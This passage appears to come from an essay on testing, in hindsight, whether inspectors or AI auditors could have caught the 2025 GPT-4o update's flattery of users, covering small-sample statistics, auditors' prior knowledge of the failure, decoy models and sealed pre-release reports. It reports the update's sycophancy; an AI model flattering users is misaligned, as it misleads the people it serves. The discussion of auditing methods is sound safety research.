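Adding up the relevant terms gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. That range is consistent with a method that would rarely have helped and with one that would usually have worked.

The test could still refute a confident version of the claim. If "would have found it" means a success rate of at least 80%, inspectors would have less than a 1% chance of finding four or fewer of the ten faults, so that result would refute the claim. If it means only "more likely than not", four hits are compatible with the claim. The result would be clearly too low only if inspectors found at most one of the ten, which would happen about 1% of the time at a true rate of 50%. The claim therefore needs to specify a success rate before the test starts.

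A method would have to fail quite consistently to be shown useless. Even if the inspectors detect none of ten failures, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate extends up to 31%. The false-alarm rate is equally hard to estimate. If the inspectors raise serious false alarms about 3 of 10 sound models, the interval runs from 7% to 65%.

The organisers would need around 92 failed models to estimate a rate of about 40% to within 10 percentage points, and they would struggle to find that many serious, well-documented failures. They could assign several teams to each model to see how much the result depends on the team, but ten teams studying GPT-4o would still provide evidence about only one fault. They could also add models with planted faults, but success at finding those may not predict success at finding faults that arise by accident.

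### AI auditors that have read about the failure

Most human inspectors have heard about GPT-4o's flattery, and AI auditors have probably been exposed to even more information about it. If a language model finished training after the spring of 2025, its training data probably includes news reports, OpenAI's post-mortem and many jokes about the update. If that model examines a copy of the update and reports flattery, the finding could come from the inspection, the training data or both.

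Memory can help an auditor in two ways. The auditor may recognise the model, for instance because the model calls itself ChatGPT or writes in a familiar style, though removing names helps with this. The auditor has also learned that chatbots flatter people and that this can become a scandal. So it will look for flattery early, as a sensible inspector would today, even if it can't tell which model it is examining.

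If a company has kept an AI model that finished training before the failure, it can use that model as an inspector with less knowledge of the failure than a newer one would have. It can also restart the model hundreds of times, which nobody can do with people. This comes close to the simulator that Déletang and colleagues had for their agents. Older models are worse auditors, though, as Sheahan's comparison of AI judges showed. A poor result might accurately reflect the AI auditors of that time, but it wouldn't show what a capable auditor without the extra knowledge could do. The organisers would also have to check that later updates to the old model hadn't added information about the failure.

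A decoy can help measure how much a newer auditor relies on memory. The organisers give the auditor a model that looks and sounds like the famous faulty one but lacks its fault. If the auditor reports flattery in 8 of 10 inspections of the faulty model and in 6 of 10 inspections of the decoy, most of its apparent success comes from expecting flattery. For GPT-4o, the late-March version would be a poor decoy because it was also too flattering.

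The organisers can also ask the auditor to guess the fault before it examines anything. If its first three guesses include flattery, finding flattery proves little. Faults that a company has never made public would make better tests, since outside auditors couldn't have read about them, but the company would have to share them with independent organisers. Once the results are public, later auditors may read about those faults, so each fault may be useful for only a few years.

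A 2026 auditor that checks every new chatbot for flattery is useful because it has learned from 2025. Its success is evidence about targeted inspection in 2026, but it can't show that inspectors would have caught the flattery in 2025.

### Writing things down before the outcome

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by starting before the failures happen. Inspectors would examine each new model before its release and seal their findings in a dated report. A year later, independent judges would compare the sealed reports with the faults discovered since. Neither people nor AI auditors could have read about a failure that hadn't happened yet. OpenAI did something similar when it registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4, though mostly for faults already on its list.

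If a company fixes what the inspectors find, the fault never reaches the public and the finding looks like a false alarm. The judges would therefore need to keep the unreleased version and check whether the reported fault was real. The other drawback is that the results would take time. Virmajoki similarly says of testing theories of history that we have to prepare for the future now and can't postpone our estimates until the tests are complete.

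Recent AI safety proposals would produce some of the records needed to test the claim, although for other purposes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever approves a system write a "Personal Understanding Statement" setting out what they do and don't understand about the decision, the system and the argument that it is safe, and whether the gaps matter. The method treats a feeling of unease as a reason to look for flaws in the safety argument. Such a statement from April 2025 could have shown whether anyone at OpenAI had connected the testers' unease with flattery before the public did. Barrett and colleagues found the method workable in two scenarios, but they haven't yet tried their tests of whether a decision-maker really understands what the statement claims.

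*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping records of safeguards, assumptions about risk and how decisions were approved, so that investigators can work out what went wrong. Those records would also help show what inspectors were looking for. A company that already keeps them would need to add only a copy of the model and its predecessor to make it possible to repeat the inspection blind, though the paper's main text doesn't propose doing so.

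The definition of an incident affects which failures anyone could study. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which lead to harms such as death, serious damage to health or major disruption of infrastructure. An update that flattered millions of people might not qualify unless someone could link it to such a harm. The definition also leaves out near misses, including faults that inspectors caught in time, so a collection based on it would contain the failures of inspection but few of its successes.

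Investigators can also study "downward counterfactuals", in which an incident turns out worse than it did, as Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) propose in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*. For GPT-4o, investigators could imagine an update that flattered people a little less absurdly, so that users enjoyed it and nobody complained for a year. This requires no claim about what inspectors would have noticed, and it suggests something to test for next time. But Aliman and colleagues acknowledge, citing Popper, that a society can't predict what it will know in the future, so a study of past incidents can still miss the next kind of failure.
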